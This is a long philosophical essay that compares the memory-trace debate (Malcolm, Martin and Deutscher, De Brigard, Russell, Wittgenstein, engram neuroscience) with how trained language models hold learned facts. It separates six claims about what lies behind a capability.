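# Whether explaining what a neural network can do requires finding internal traces or representations

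## Six different claims about what lies behind a capability

A neural network is a computer program that acquires its abilities from examples. Programmers write the general design, and a training process then adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the examples well. The trained network may name the city a landmark is in, recognise a face or translate a sentence. Each of these is a capability, something the system does reliably across a range of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training, not the capabilities themselves, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

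Researchers who want to explain a capability usually look inside the network for the part responsible. Memory researchers have similarly looked for a memory trace, a lasting internal change that an experience causes and that helps a person remember later. The philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Norman Malcolm denied that an explanation of remembering needs a trace. Whether they were right, about people or about networks, depends a good deal on what "trace" means, and people use the word for at least six claims of very different strength. Distinguishing these claims requires some knowledge of how a network works.

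### How a network learns and runs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the network computes new ones for each input using the same weights. In training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes repeating this step over millions or billions of examples as gradually tuning the whole network.

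A language model is a network that does this with text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training task is to give a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The dominant design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. Two kinds of component do the updating. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take on information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part works on the vector of one token at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

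$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the feed-forward part adds. Every layer adds to what is already there, and the model's prediction comes from the last token's vector after the last layer. Chatbots go through further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of responses, which adjusts the model again.

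A model's weights do not normally change once it is in use, but a growing number of methods update them during deployment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on such methods, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) has a separate category for learning at run time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things loosely called a language model's memory: what training has left in the weights, the text of the current prompt, an external store the system can consult, such as a database, and the temporary activations.

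### A model, a prompt and four questions

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a language model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. A single correct completion is less than a capability, which would be naming Seattle however someone words the question, or naming the right city for landmarks in general. This capability resembles what psychologists call semantic memory, memory for facts about the world, which they distinguish from procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies that results from its experience may count as memory in the broadest sense.

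Someone who asks why a model answers "Seattle" may want to know any of several things. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, illustrate the general point with the Titanic. The ship sank because it hit an iceberg, because the builders used poor rivets and steel, because the crew lacked binoculars and saw the ice too late, and because the crew was in a hurry. These answers can all be true because they address different things that people want to know. For a capability, at least four such things are worth separating.

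The origin question is how the system acquired the capability. In the Space Needle case, the training text contained sentences linking the building to Seattle, and training shifted the weights until the model predicted such sentences well. We can give this answer without looking inside the network.

The production question is how the network gets from this prompt to this output. People who ask it usually want a mechanistic explanation, which shows how parts and their activities are organised to bring about the result. Sharkey and colleagues associate the narrow form of the question, why the model made a particular decision, and the wide form, how it solves a whole class of problems, with different strands of research. People can easily mistake an answer to the origin question for an answer to this one. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because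 developers trained a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. The inference fails because the training objective does not fully describe what the trained model does.

A contrast question is about why a system succeeds in one case and fails in another, or why one system succeeds where another fails. *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) uses poison as an example. If one person swallows cyanide and dies, the cyanide may be enough to explain the death. If two people swallow it and only one dies, the cyanide doesn't explain the difference, and one has to look for something that happened between the swallowing and the outcome. Perhaps the survivor's blood was rich in a form of vitamin B12 that bound the poison.

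The change question is what would have made, or would now make, a difference. De Brigard takes this idea from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation is valuable because it shows how the outcome would vary if its causes varied. In the Space Needle example, candidates include different training text, a different prompt, and a direct change to some of the weights.

### The six claims

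1. Learning leaves a lasting change in the system. After training, the weights differ from what they were.
2. That change helps cause the later performance. The model outputs "Seattle" partly because of it.
3. A distinguishable part of the change belongs to this memory or skill. In principle one could separate the Space Needle's share from the Eiffel Tower's.
4. That part represents what the system learned. It carries the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and the network uses it because it does.
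5. That part occupies a delimited place, such as one layer, a small set of weights, or a direction (a fixed pattern across many activations).
6. No adequate explanation of the capability can leave it out.

Researchers' everyday vocabulary combines these claims. Meng and colleagues open their paper with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" Taking that question literally means accepting the first five claims before seeing an experiment, though the paper does go on to report experiments. Neuroscientists' definitions of the engram, their word for the physical trace of a memory, also combine several claims. According to *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research*, the biologist Richard Semon, who coined the term, held that an engram must persist, produce recall when something reactivates it, have specific content, and be able to lie dormant. These requirements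 cover claims 1, 2 and 4, and partly rely on claim 3. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* lists four tests for engram neurons. Three concern learning and causation: the neurons change during learning, activating them artificially brings the memory back, and blocking them prevents recall. The fourth requires that they form a small subset selectively activated by one distinct memory, which makes claims 3 and 5 part of the definition.

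### Why each claim needs its own evidence

Claim 1 can be true when claim 2 is false. A model may have learned about the Space Needle in training but answer a question about it from a prompt that already contains the word "Seattle", or by looking the building up in a database, so that the change in its weights contributes nothing. To exclude this, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a model on invented facts one at a time and then asked it questions without the fact in the prompt. Any effect of the training therefore had to lie in the weights. After twenty facts, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the probability it gave to a plain statement of the fact still kept 69% of the rise produced by training. Some of the change therefore remained after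 the model had lost the capability of answering the questions, although a raised probability could itself be considered a kind of performance.

The first two claims are hard to deny for a network with fixed weights, no database and no hint in the prompt. The same network with its starting weights does not produce "Seattle", and only the weights differ. The main dispute about networks starts at claim 3. The first two claims are easier to dispute for people, because nobody can compare a brain before and after learning with everything else held constant.

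A very small model shows how claim 2 can hold without claim 3. It multiplies its input by a single weight, and its training examples are 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6. The standard least-squares fit sets the weight to (2 + 8 + 18)/14 = 2. This weight is a lasting result of learning, and it causes the model to give the correct answer 4 for the input 2. The example 2→4 contributes the term 8/14 to the sum, but that term does not behave like a separate memory. Subtracting it from the weight makes all three answers wrong, while refitting the model without that example gives a weight of 2 again. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports the corresponding worry about people. Critics of traces observe that many past experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it hard to say which of them it is a trace of.

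A part that belongs to one skill also doesn't have to represent anything. A guitarist's calluses come from practice, last a long time, help later playing and have an exact location, but they carry no information that the player uses. A network could contain similar parts, which make a performance possible or smoother without representing anything. Showing that a part does represent something requires some account of content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, insist on a distinction that the literature often blurs, between the vehicle (the internal state that does the representing) and the content (what it represents). Finding a state that responds to the Space Needle identifies a possible vehicle, but leaves open whether its content is a fact about a building or only a link between words.

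Claims 3 and 4 can both hold where claim 5 fails. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, worked with an image classifier with ten classes, one of them cats. From the inputs reaching each layer, they calculated which share of the layer's weights served a given class. Subtracting the share for one class erased recognition of that class and left the other classes intact. (Their formula returns the same 8/14 for the one-weight model above, but subtraction works in a large network because it has many more dimensions, so the inputs for different classes can occupy largely different ones.) The share for cats is spread across every layer, so if it represents cats, as Kwon and colleagues suppose, the representation spans the network's full depth. A component can also matter a great deal without being where the fact is stored, since, as Salehjahromi and colleagues note, a strong causal effect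 at one component may only mark an important step in a distributed process. Mace and colleagues would loosen claim 5 for brains as well. They propose to think of an engram as a causal pattern that different physical structures can realise, rather than as a stable physical thing.

Unlike the first five claims, which describe the system, claim 6 is about what people must mention when they explain it, so no discovery inside a network can establish it on its own. Even if someone found one small set of weights that stored the Space Needle's location, the training text would still explain where the network's ability to give that location came from. An advocate of claim 6 therefore has to say which question can't be answered without mentioning the trace, and why.

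De Brigard does this for the contrast and change questions. Suppose you and Mary both watch a boat capsize, from the same spot and with equally good eyes, but only you remember it. Having seen the boat cannot explain the difference, because Mary saw it too. Something between the event and the recall must differ, and De Brigard concludes that memory traces belong in the explanation. De Brigard allows that citing the past event may be enough when the only thing to explain is a successful recollection. The argument focuses on the trace's causal role, so it connects claim 6 to claim 2 and does not depend on the trace having a particular location.

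The argument still leaves a gap between "something intermediate" and "a trace". One of De Brigard's own suggestions, that Mary has seen too many boats capsize lately, is about her history. O'Neill and colleagues found a close parallel when they trained models on one fact, then on ten more, and tested the first again. The models still answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts had been taught through varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they had been taught by bare repetition. How the first fact had been taught made no clear difference. We can therefore answer both a contrast question and a change question by citing only the training that came in between. Later training can affect an earlier fact only through the weights, as a defender of traces will reply, and this supports claims 1 and 2. But the explanation does not therefore have to describe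 those weights. The case for looking inside is stronger where the outside histories match completely, as when two networks learn from the same text in the same order but, because they started from different random weights, only one completes the sentence with "Seattle".

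## Memory traces and the argument that remembering requires them

Philosophers disputed what must lie between an experience and its recollection long before anyone had a trained network to open. Malcolm was the best-known opponent of traces, and some defenders of traces, De Brigard among them, now use Malcolm's own description of what a trace would be. Suppose a person has an experience E and later a recollection R of it. A memory trace M is then something that exists in the time between and meets three conditions:

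- The causal condition: E causes M, and M causes R.
- The retention condition: M takes on the content of the experience and keeps it unchanged until the person recalls it.
- The isomorphism condition: M has the same structure as what the person remembers. *Book Reviews*, a notice of Malcolm's *Memory and Mind* (1977), illustrates the idea with a gramophone record, where the features of the groove correspond one to one to the music.

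The causal condition combines claims 1 and 2, that learning leaves a lasting change and that this change helps cause the later performance. It also includes claim 3, because M has to be the trace of this one experience. The retention condition is a strict version of claim 4, that the trace represents what the person learned. The list does not include claim 5, that the trace has a delimited place.

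Many philosophers who accept traces doubt the retention and isomorphism conditions. Some think recall partly rebuilds an event and so cannot simply deliver preserved content. Others think an experience has no structure for a trace to copy. The older argument was about the causal condition.

### The painter and the causal condition

In 1963 Malcolm held that our ordinary talk of remembering implies nothing about causes. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher replied in *Remembering* (1966), using stories in which someone seems to remember without knowing it. In one, a painter believes he has made up a landscape, but his parents recognise it as the view from a house where they all lived many years before. Martin and Deutscher judge that he painted from memory, because the only reasonable explanation of the picture is that he once saw the view.

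Their analysis, as Sutton and Windhorst (2009) quote it in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, has three parts. First, the person represents the past thing within certain limits of accuracy. Second, the person observed it, or had it if it was private, like an itch. Third, the past experience was "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that was operative in producing the present representation. A condition is operative if it actually helps to bring about the result, even if something else would have brought about the same result without it.

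De Brigard points out that one natural way of laying out the argument is circular. If we assume that a recollection the experience didn't cause is no recollection, and add that the painter is recollecting, it follows that his experience caused the picture. But the assumption is just the conclusion turned round. De Brigard therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation:

1. The painter is clearly remembering.
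2. If remembering requires that the past experience cause the recollection, that would explain why his case counts as remembering.
3. No other hypothesis explains this as well.
4. So remembering probably does require it.

Very little changes if someone rejects the first premise and says that the painter is only influenced by something he once saw. The picture still matches a real view in detail, the match still needs explaining, and his having seen the view still explains it.

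Martin and Deutscher need further cases to show that remembering requires a trace and not only a causal link to the experience. In one, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then repeats to him what Kent had told him. Kent can now describe the first accident, and his experience of it is one cause of his description, but he is repeating what Gray said, not remembering. For Kent to remember, the causal chain has to run through something the experience left in him.

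Requiring the causal chain to stay inside the body would not be enough to distinguish remembering from other cases. Martin and Deutscher describe a student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but he does not remember what he read in the book. They also imagine creatures that receive a metal box at birth, remember as we do while connected to it, and can remember nothing when separated from it. Sutton and Windhorst conclude that what matters is how traces relate to the past experience and what part they play in the present activity of remembering, not where they are. So one of the founding arguments for traces explicitly does not depend on claim 5.

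A different story is used to argue that the trace must have content. In the version in Michaelian and Robins (2018), *Beyond the Causal Theory*, a man called Roger is hypnotised at a magic show, which leaves him liable to fall into a highly suggestible state. Later, while he is in that state, a friend describes the show to him and he accepts the description. The experience left a lasting state in Roger that helped to produce his account of the show, but the account is not a memory. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher require the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. This is a weaker requirement than the gramophone groove suggests, because the trace need only have at least as many features as there are details that the person can relate.

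This requirement distinguishes remembering from other things, but it doesn't improve the explanation of what Roger says. His suggestibility and his friend's words explain that completely. A language model that answers "Seattle" because the word is in its prompt is in much the same position as Roger. Training has given it the ability to use what a prompt contains, and the prompt supplies the city.

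### Causes that act across a gap

Martin and Deutscher think that anyone who accepts the causal condition must also accept traces. De Brigard reconstructs their reasoning as follows: time passes between the experience and the recollection, and a cause cannot act across a gap in time, so there must be an intermediate that the experience directly causes and that directly causes the recollection. Rosen's *An Argument for the Logical Notion of a Memory Trace* (1975) formally deduces the trace from assumptions that include the contiguity of causes and effects in space and time.

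The argument then depends on whether causes must be contiguous with their effects, which Bertrand Russell had already questioned in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Suppose you smell peat smoke and recall an occasion when you smelt it before. The smoke alone can't be the cause, since it does not have that effect on other people. Russell proposed that the past occasion and the present smell are together the immediate cause of the recollection, and he called this "mnemic causation". Laws of memory would take the form "A, B and C in the past, together with X now, cause Y now", and would not mention anything in between. Russell preferred laws that mentioned only what people had observed, and nobody had observed an engram.

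C. D. Broad objected to Russell's idea that a past experience can directly cause remembering, on the grounds that the experience no longer exists and so cannot do anything now. Bernecker (2001) argues in *Russell on Mnemic Causation* that this objection fails for two reasons. It assumes that causes do something to their effects, whereas for Russell a cause is only what its effect regularly follows. It would also count against ordinary causation, where some interval, however small, separates a cause from its effect. Wittgenstein was sympathetic to Russell's idea and asked why an event had to leave a trace at all.

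Russell doubted that mnemic causation was the final explanation, and took it as a working hypothesis that experience affects later behaviour only by changing the body. But the evidence did not establish this hypothesis. The loss of memories after brain injury shows that a suitable brain state is necessary for remembering, but not that it is sufficient, since a past occurrence might also be needed.

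In a neural network we can run the test that Russell lacked. If someone copies the weights onto a computer that has never processed a training example and gives the copy the same prompt, the copy assigns the same probabilities to the same words, apart from small rounding differences. Whatever training contributed to the answer must therefore be in the present weights, so we don't need mnemic causation to explain it.

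Malcolm's argument in *Memory and Mind* is harder to answer, because it concerns explanation and leaves open what causation is. You tell a friend that a boat capsized last week, and when the friend asks how you know, you reply, "Because I saw it happen." By then Malcolm agreed with Martin and Deutscher that this is in a sense a causal explanation, but he thought it did not imply a process filling the time between the event and the telling. It would be bizarre for your friend to ask whether you were sure that such a process had been going on all week. Malcolm concluded that without the assumption of a process, the argument from causes to traces fails. He regarded the trace as a theoretical construct that people infer from remembering and have never observed in the way that dentists observe cavities. The notice in *Book Reviews* summarizes his conclusion as the view that our remembering is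 a brute fact.

Malcolm is surely right about the conversation, since people explained one another's memories perfectly well before anyone knew what a neuron was. But a process can be necessary for an event even when an explanation of the event doesn't imply it. "The window broke because a ball hit it" implies nothing about how cracks spread through glass, but they still have to spread for the window to break. So Malcolm's argument counts against claim 6, that no adequate explanation can leave the trace out, at least for questions like the friend's, but not against claims 1 and 2.

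Bernecker tries to show that Russell's theory, though coherent, explains less than traces do. In one example, Oscar is so depressed that his memory turns every pleasant meeting into an unpleasant one. If he now believes that a certain meeting was unpleasant, and it was, he still does not remember this, because he would have believed it whatever the meeting had been like. Getting something into memory therefore requires sensitivity to what happened, but retrieving it does not. In another example, Bert has taken a drug that makes him repeat anything plausible that people suggest to him. When he recalls something unprompted, he does remember it, although a prompt would have made him say the same thing without any memory of it. Bernecker argues that a single undivided link between past and present cannot have both of these features, so he divides it at a trace. The argument shows that a theory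 of memory needs to treat the two stages differently, but not that there is a thing at the point of division. Bernecker compares the status of the concept of a trace to that of the equator or a centre of gravity.

### Two witnesses and an intervention

De Brigard agrees with Malcolm that the friend's question would be odd, but says it would be just as odd to ask a coroner whether some causal process linked swallowing the cyanide to the death. He answers Malcolm by contrasting you, who remember the boat, with Mary, who saw the same boat and has forgotten it. The same kind of contrast applies when one person remembers more than another. If you and Mary had equally good views of the boat, but only she remembers a red fender on its starboard side, something that happened afterward may explain the difference, such as a dose of strychnine, which improves retention in some mammals. The contrast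 can also be between two occasions for one person, who fails a test while short of sleep and passes it after a good night's sleep.

De Brigard concludes that Martin and Deutscher were wrong to introduce traces only to avoid a gap in time, after using the past event to explain the recollection. De Brigard instead makes the trace part of the causal condition from the start, so that the experience together with a trace of it causes the recollection, or is at least causally relevant to it.

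Woodward's theory of causation supplies the test for what belongs in the middle. Roughly, M is a cause of R if some intervention on M would change R. An intervention is a change from outside that meets four requirements:

- It changes M.
- It overrides whatever normally sets M.
- It affects R, if at all, only by way of M.
- It is independent of any other causes of R.

Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, which causes a build-up of lactic acid that can kill. Doctors can prevent the death by treating patients after they swallow the poison, which shows that something between the poisoning and the death affects the outcome. De Brigard cites a similar intervention in memory research, a 1963 study in which Flexner and colleagues injected puromycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into the hippocampus of trained mice, a part of the brain important for forming memories. The mice were then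 worse at retaining what they had recently learned. If the drug had simply made them too ill to respond, it would have changed their behavior without acting on a memory trace, so the experimenters needed comparison drugs that did not impair retention.

De Brigard's argument has an advantage over the argument from gaps because it relies on Woodward's theory of causation. Sarah Robins notes, in a chapter of Nadel and Aronowitz (2025), *Space, Time, and Memory*, that this theory does not require causes to be contiguous with their effects. De Brigard therefore does not need the premise that Malcolm and Russell rejected. He needs only the fact that doing something to people after an event can change what they recall.

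A follower of Russell can still reply by adding the drug to the list of past occurrences. The boat, then the drug, then the question would together cause a blank. This law accounts for the contrast without mentioning a trace. The reply no longer works when the outside histories match but the outcomes differ, or when someone copies a network's weights.

De Brigard considers the objection that Malcolm was only talking about successful remembering, so Mary's forgetting is irrelevant. Al, Bea and Cory all see the boat capsize. Al remembers the red bow but not which way the boat rolled. Bea remembers the red bow but gets the direction wrong. Cory gets the direction right but remembers the bow as purple. If success means remembering every detail correctly, all three fail, as does almost everyone almost all the time. If success comes in degrees, any account of it must also explain why one person's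 memory is better than another's. This reply seems right to me, and it makes it very hard to avoid asking why one person remembers what another forgets.

 

### What has to be in between

The cyanide comparison also shows how little the argument establishes. Lactic acid is the kind of intermediate that De Brigard's reasoning requires, since the poison causes it, it causes the death, and removing it changes the outcome. But it isn't a record of the cyanide, because other conditions also produce it and nothing in it represents a poison. Several of the differences De Brigard suggests between Mary and you are of this kind. Damage to Mary's temporal lobes, or trouble moving information into long-term memory, would explain why she forgot lunch as well as why she forgot the boat. Another suggestion, that she wasn't paying attention, concerns the event rather than the time after it.

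So the contrast between remembering and forgetting alone supports claims 1 and 2 and the existence of some intermediate difference, which may be quite general. Claim 3, that a distinguishable part of the change belongs to this memory, requires a narrower contrast. If Mary remembers lunch and the drive home as well as you do and has forgotten only the boat, a general fault cannot explain her forgetting. You and Mary must differ in something that affects this memory and not the others.

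There is also a way to get part of claim 4 without any forgetting. Had the bow been purple, a good witness would have said purple. Let M be the witness's entire bodily state at some moment between the event and the report, and suppose that the event can affect the report only through M, with no photographs or helpful friends. Information theory then gives

$$I(E;R) \le I(E;M)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If the bow could equally well have been red or purple, and the boat could equally well have rolled to port or starboard, there are four possible events. A witness who would report each of them correctly gives 2 bits of information about what happened, so M must carry at least 2 bits, which takes at least four distinguishable states. This is close to what Martin and Deutscher asked for when they required the trace to have as many features as the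 details a person can relate.

Robins cites a 2020 study by Diamond and colleagues on how much people retain. The researchers tested hospital employees who had been trained to fit a mask, and other people who had toured a hospital foyer full of art. None of them had known during the experience that their memory would be tested. The mask group recalled 40 to 50 details each on average, and more than 95% of those that the researchers could check were right, even one to two years later. Memory scientists and other academics whom the team surveyed guessed that a healthy 30-year-old recalling a museum tour after two days would be 20% to 30% accurate, but people of about that age who had taken the foyer tour were about 94% accurate. People in free recall choose what to mention, which raises their measured accuracy. Still, general knowledge of hospitals would not supply many of the particular details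 of one foyer, and Robins considers the retention of such particulars the best reason to believe in traces.

M is the whole state of the person, so the inequality allows the information to be spread across all of M and mixed with information from many other days, with no separate part for the boat. It also does not require M to resemble the event or to stay the same from one week to the next. Claim 4 says that the state carries information and that the system uses the state because of that information. The inequality supports only the first part.

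The retention condition is harder to defend, because ordinary recall draws on several sources at once. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers it as blue. After someone she trusts tells her it was green, she remembers a green car. Her memory becomes accurate only because someone else's testimony alters it. Martin and Deutscher would have to deny that she remembers the colour, or loosen their requirement that an unbroken causal chain connect each remembered detail to the experience. De Brigard also thinks the retention and isomorphism conditions need rethinking, though he holds that traces are indispensable.

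### Switching a memory on

In mice, neuroscientists can now intervene on specific neurons rather than the whole hippocampus, mainly through optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Researchers genetically alter mice so that active neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and a drug in the food blocks this labelling except while the mouse is learning something. They can later reactivate the labelled neurons with a flash of light through an optical fibre.

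Sheena Josselyn and Susumu Tonegawa, two of the neuroscientists behind this work, reviewed it in 2020. The field has four criteria for an engram: learning has changed a particular subset of neurons (specificity), those neurons become active again at recall (reactivation), switching them on brings the memory back (sufficiency), and blocking them prevents recall (necessity).

Researchers have tested each criterion experimentally. Reijmers and colleagues (2007) labelled neurons that were active in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, while mice learned to fear a tone or a place. Some of these neurons became active again at recall, and mice with more reactivated neurons showed stronger fear. To test necessity, Han and colleagues (2009) used a virus to make scattered amygdala neurons more likely to take part in a new fear memory, then killed those neurons after training. The mice stopped freezing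 at the tone that had been paired with a shock. Killing a similar number of neurons chosen without regard to the memory did not have this effect.

Liu and colleagues (2012) tested sufficiency. They labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while mice received shocks in one box, and then put the mice in a different box where they had never been shocked. The mice froze when light reactivated the labelled cells, and mostly stopped when the light went off. Ramirez and colleagues (2013) labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, and the next day reactivated those cells with light while the mice received shocks somewhere else. The mice then froze in the harmless box, although they had never received a shock there, but not in a third, unfamiliar box. The fear was tied to a particular place, and this kind of narrow contrast supports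 claim 3.

Roy and colleagues (2016) used mice bred to develop something like early Alzheimer's disease. A day after a shock, these mice behaved as if they had forgotten it, but shining light on the labelled cells made them freeze. Two mice could therefore both fail to recall something when only one had lost the memory, and without the light their behaviour would not show the difference.

Freezing is a single response, and it can show that a mouse treats this box as the dangerous one but not whether the mouse recalls anything about the day of the shock. Activating cells shows that they can start the process, but most of what the mouse learned could still be stored in the connections between them or further along the pathway.

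Vetere and colleagues (2019) produced the most awkward result for the philosophical definition by giving mice a memory of something that had not happened. They used light to stimulate the nerve endings that normally respond to a particular smell while also stimulating brain pathways that signal reward or aversion. The mice had never encountered the smell, or anything pleasant or unpleasant paired with it. When they later met the real smell, they approached or avoided it depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated. This is the closest anyone has come to Russell's missing test in a brain, because a suitable present state was enough to produce the behaviour without the corresponding past event. By Martin and Deutscher's conditions, these mice remember nothing, since no experience of the smell produced the state. The inner state explains how the mice behave, and its history only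 determines whether that behaviour counts as remembering.

Later work has complicated the idea that an engram is a fixed set of cells. Tomé and colleagues (2024) used a computer model and experiments on the dentate gyrus of mice, and found that neurons drop out of an engram and others join it in the hours after learning. As this happens, the memory becomes more selective, and the mice come to distinguish a dangerous place from a neutral one. These findings sharpen a worry that De Brigard credits to Robins: if a memory's physical vehicle keeps changing, it is unclear what makes it the vehicle of the same content. Robins answers that a trace must be discrete, meaning it can survive interference from other memories, but that a discrete trace can still be spread across many regions and change its physical form over time.

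## Retaining an ability and recognising something without a stored record

Someone could accept Martin and Deutscher's account of causes and still deny that people store memories. Months of training strengthen a runner's heart, and the change lasts and helps in later races, but it is not a record of the runs. Perhaps experience similarly gives people the ability to remember without leaving a record of what happened. This criticism rejects claim 4, that part of what learning leaves behind represents what the person learned, but it need not reject claims 1 and 2. It goes back to Wittgenstein, who also attacked the causal claims in some of his remarks.

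### Two seeds that look the same

In late autumn 1947 Wittgenstein dictated remarks now published in the first volume of *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. Klagge, in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, notes that Wittgenstein later cut several of them out of the typescript and kept them in a box for further use. In remark 905 Wittgenstein describes recognising a man he saw years ago and remembering his name. He asks why this must have a cause in his nervous system, and "Why must a trace have been left behind?" He suggests that there might be a regularity in what people remember with no corresponding regularity in their bodies. If this upsets our concept of causality, he thinks the concept should be upset.

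In remark 903, Wittgenstein compares thoughts to plants. As van Gennip explains it, we take one seed from a plant of kind A and one from a plant of kind B. No examination finds a difference between the seeds, yet a seed from an A always grows into an A and a seed from a B into a B. We could predict the plant only from the seed's history. Wittgenstein suggests that the order in what people say and write might likewise come out of something with no order in it. In remark 909 he asks why a natural law shouldn't connect the beginning and end states of a system while leaving out the states in between.

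Scholars disagree about how much of this Wittgenstein meant. Moyal-Sharrock (2009), in *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate*, thinks he took it for granted that thinking depends on the brain, and denied only that the brain contains a copy of each thought with the same structure. McDonough (2004), in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*, reads the seed remark as a positive doctrine of emergence, in which a mechanism's parts cannot fully account for the order in thought and language.

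Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, rejects several milder interpretations. One is that Wittgenstein foresaw neural networks, where no single structure need correspond to a given thought. But people who study neural networks are investigating mechanisms, and Wittgenstein suggests that some psychological phenomena may have no mechanism to investigate. Another interpretation compares the seeds to radioactive atoms, which can be identical and still decay at different times. But identical atoms have the same probability of decaying, whereas Wittgenstein's seeds reliably do different things.

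Unlike Wittgenstein's seeds, trained neural networks cannot have a regularity of behaviour with nothing physical behind it. Copying a network's weights copies its behaviour, as the test of Russell's theory showed, so if two networks of the same design reliably answer the same question differently, their weights must differ. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions because the program makes random choices, but then its copies, like the atoms, all have the same probabilities. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates those choices, also fixes the answer.

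The result for networks would probably not have bothered Wittgenstein. In remark 918 he imagines someone objecting that nobody would talk this way about a machine, and he replies by asking who says an animal's body is a machine in this sense. The result doesn't refute his suggestion about animals, but experiments that switch on memories in mice make it hard to believe there too.

Remark 909 is more plausible as a point about laws. The effect of later training that O'Neill and colleagues found is a regularity of the kind the remark describes, because we can state it without mentioning the weights in between.

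### Keeping an ability and keeping a record

Wittgenstein also made a more modest suggestion, which does not require gaps in the causal chain. He thought that people might one day conclude that no copy in the nervous system corresponds to a particular thought or memory. Bennett and Hacker (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, a book that first appeared in 2003, give an argument for a view of this kind. Bennett is a neuroscientist and Hacker a philosopher. The argument, which Moyal-Sharrock quotes, goes roughly as follows:

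1. Remembering something is retaining knowledge that one has acquired.
2. Knowledge is an ability, or close to one. Someone who knows where the Space Needle is can answer questions about it and correct other people's mistakes.
3. So remembering is retaining an ability.
4. A person can retain an ability but cannot store one. What people store is an inscription, as when they write a fact down and put the paper in a filing cabinet.
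5. So remembering does not imply storage.

Bennett and Hacker accept that retaining an ability depends on retaining certain structures in the brain, so they do not dispute claims 1 and 2. But they deny that the structures contain what the person knows in the way the cabinet contains the paper.

Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, distinguishes an ability from several things that people confuse with it. For a model that can name the Space Needle's city, these are:

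- the exercise of the ability, which is the model's output of "Seattle" on a particular occasion;
- the conditions for exercising it, such as a working computer and a prompt in a language the model can handle;
- the possessor, which is the model;
- the vehicle, which is whatever physically sustains the ability, here some or all of the weights.

The word "vehicle" is sometimes used for an internal state that represents something. Glock uses it more broadly, so that a vehicle need not represent anything. A researcher who shows that certain weights sustain the ability has located its vehicle. The ability itself has no location, just as a car's top speed has no location even though its engine is under the bonnet.

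Saying that a model has retained an ability does not, on its own, explain much, because it mostly restates what we wanted to explain. Levy (2014), in *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, points out that objects have abilities and other dispositions because of their physical properties. A vase is fragile because of the bonds between its molecules, and scientists can study those bonds. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a model gets from the prompt to "Seattle" still has to study its weights, even if they contain no record of the fact.

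The distinction between retaining and storing is less sharp than Bennett and Hacker suggest. Wittgenstein observed that remembering a poem means being able to reproduce it, and many language models can recite well-known poems. If the prompt gives no help, the weights must carry at least as much information about the poem as the recitation does, for the same reason that a witness's body must carry information about the boat. It is harder to say whether this makes the weights a stored copy of the poem.

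A compressed file of the poem looks nothing like the poem, and we can get the text back only by running a program, but we still say that the file stores the poem. One reason is that everything particular to the poem is in the file. The program can unpack any other file in the same format, and deleting this one doesn't affect it. A language model has no such division, because the weights that carry information about the poem also produce the recitation and everything else the model does. I think a system stores something to the extent that we can separate the record from whatever uses it, so storage is a matter of degree.

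Some neuroscientists have also given up the idea of storage but kept traces. Wolpaw, in *Memory in Neuroscience*, argues that the idea of memory as information stored in the brain does not help us understand the nervous system. Wolpaw defines memories as sequences of events that connect remote experience to present behaviour, including persistent events that bridge the time between. This definition keeps claims 1 and 2. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, a thesis from a laboratory that studies engrams, treats engrams as physical conditions for memory rather than as memories, and complains that "information storage" does not name any scientific theory.

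### Whether a part can remember

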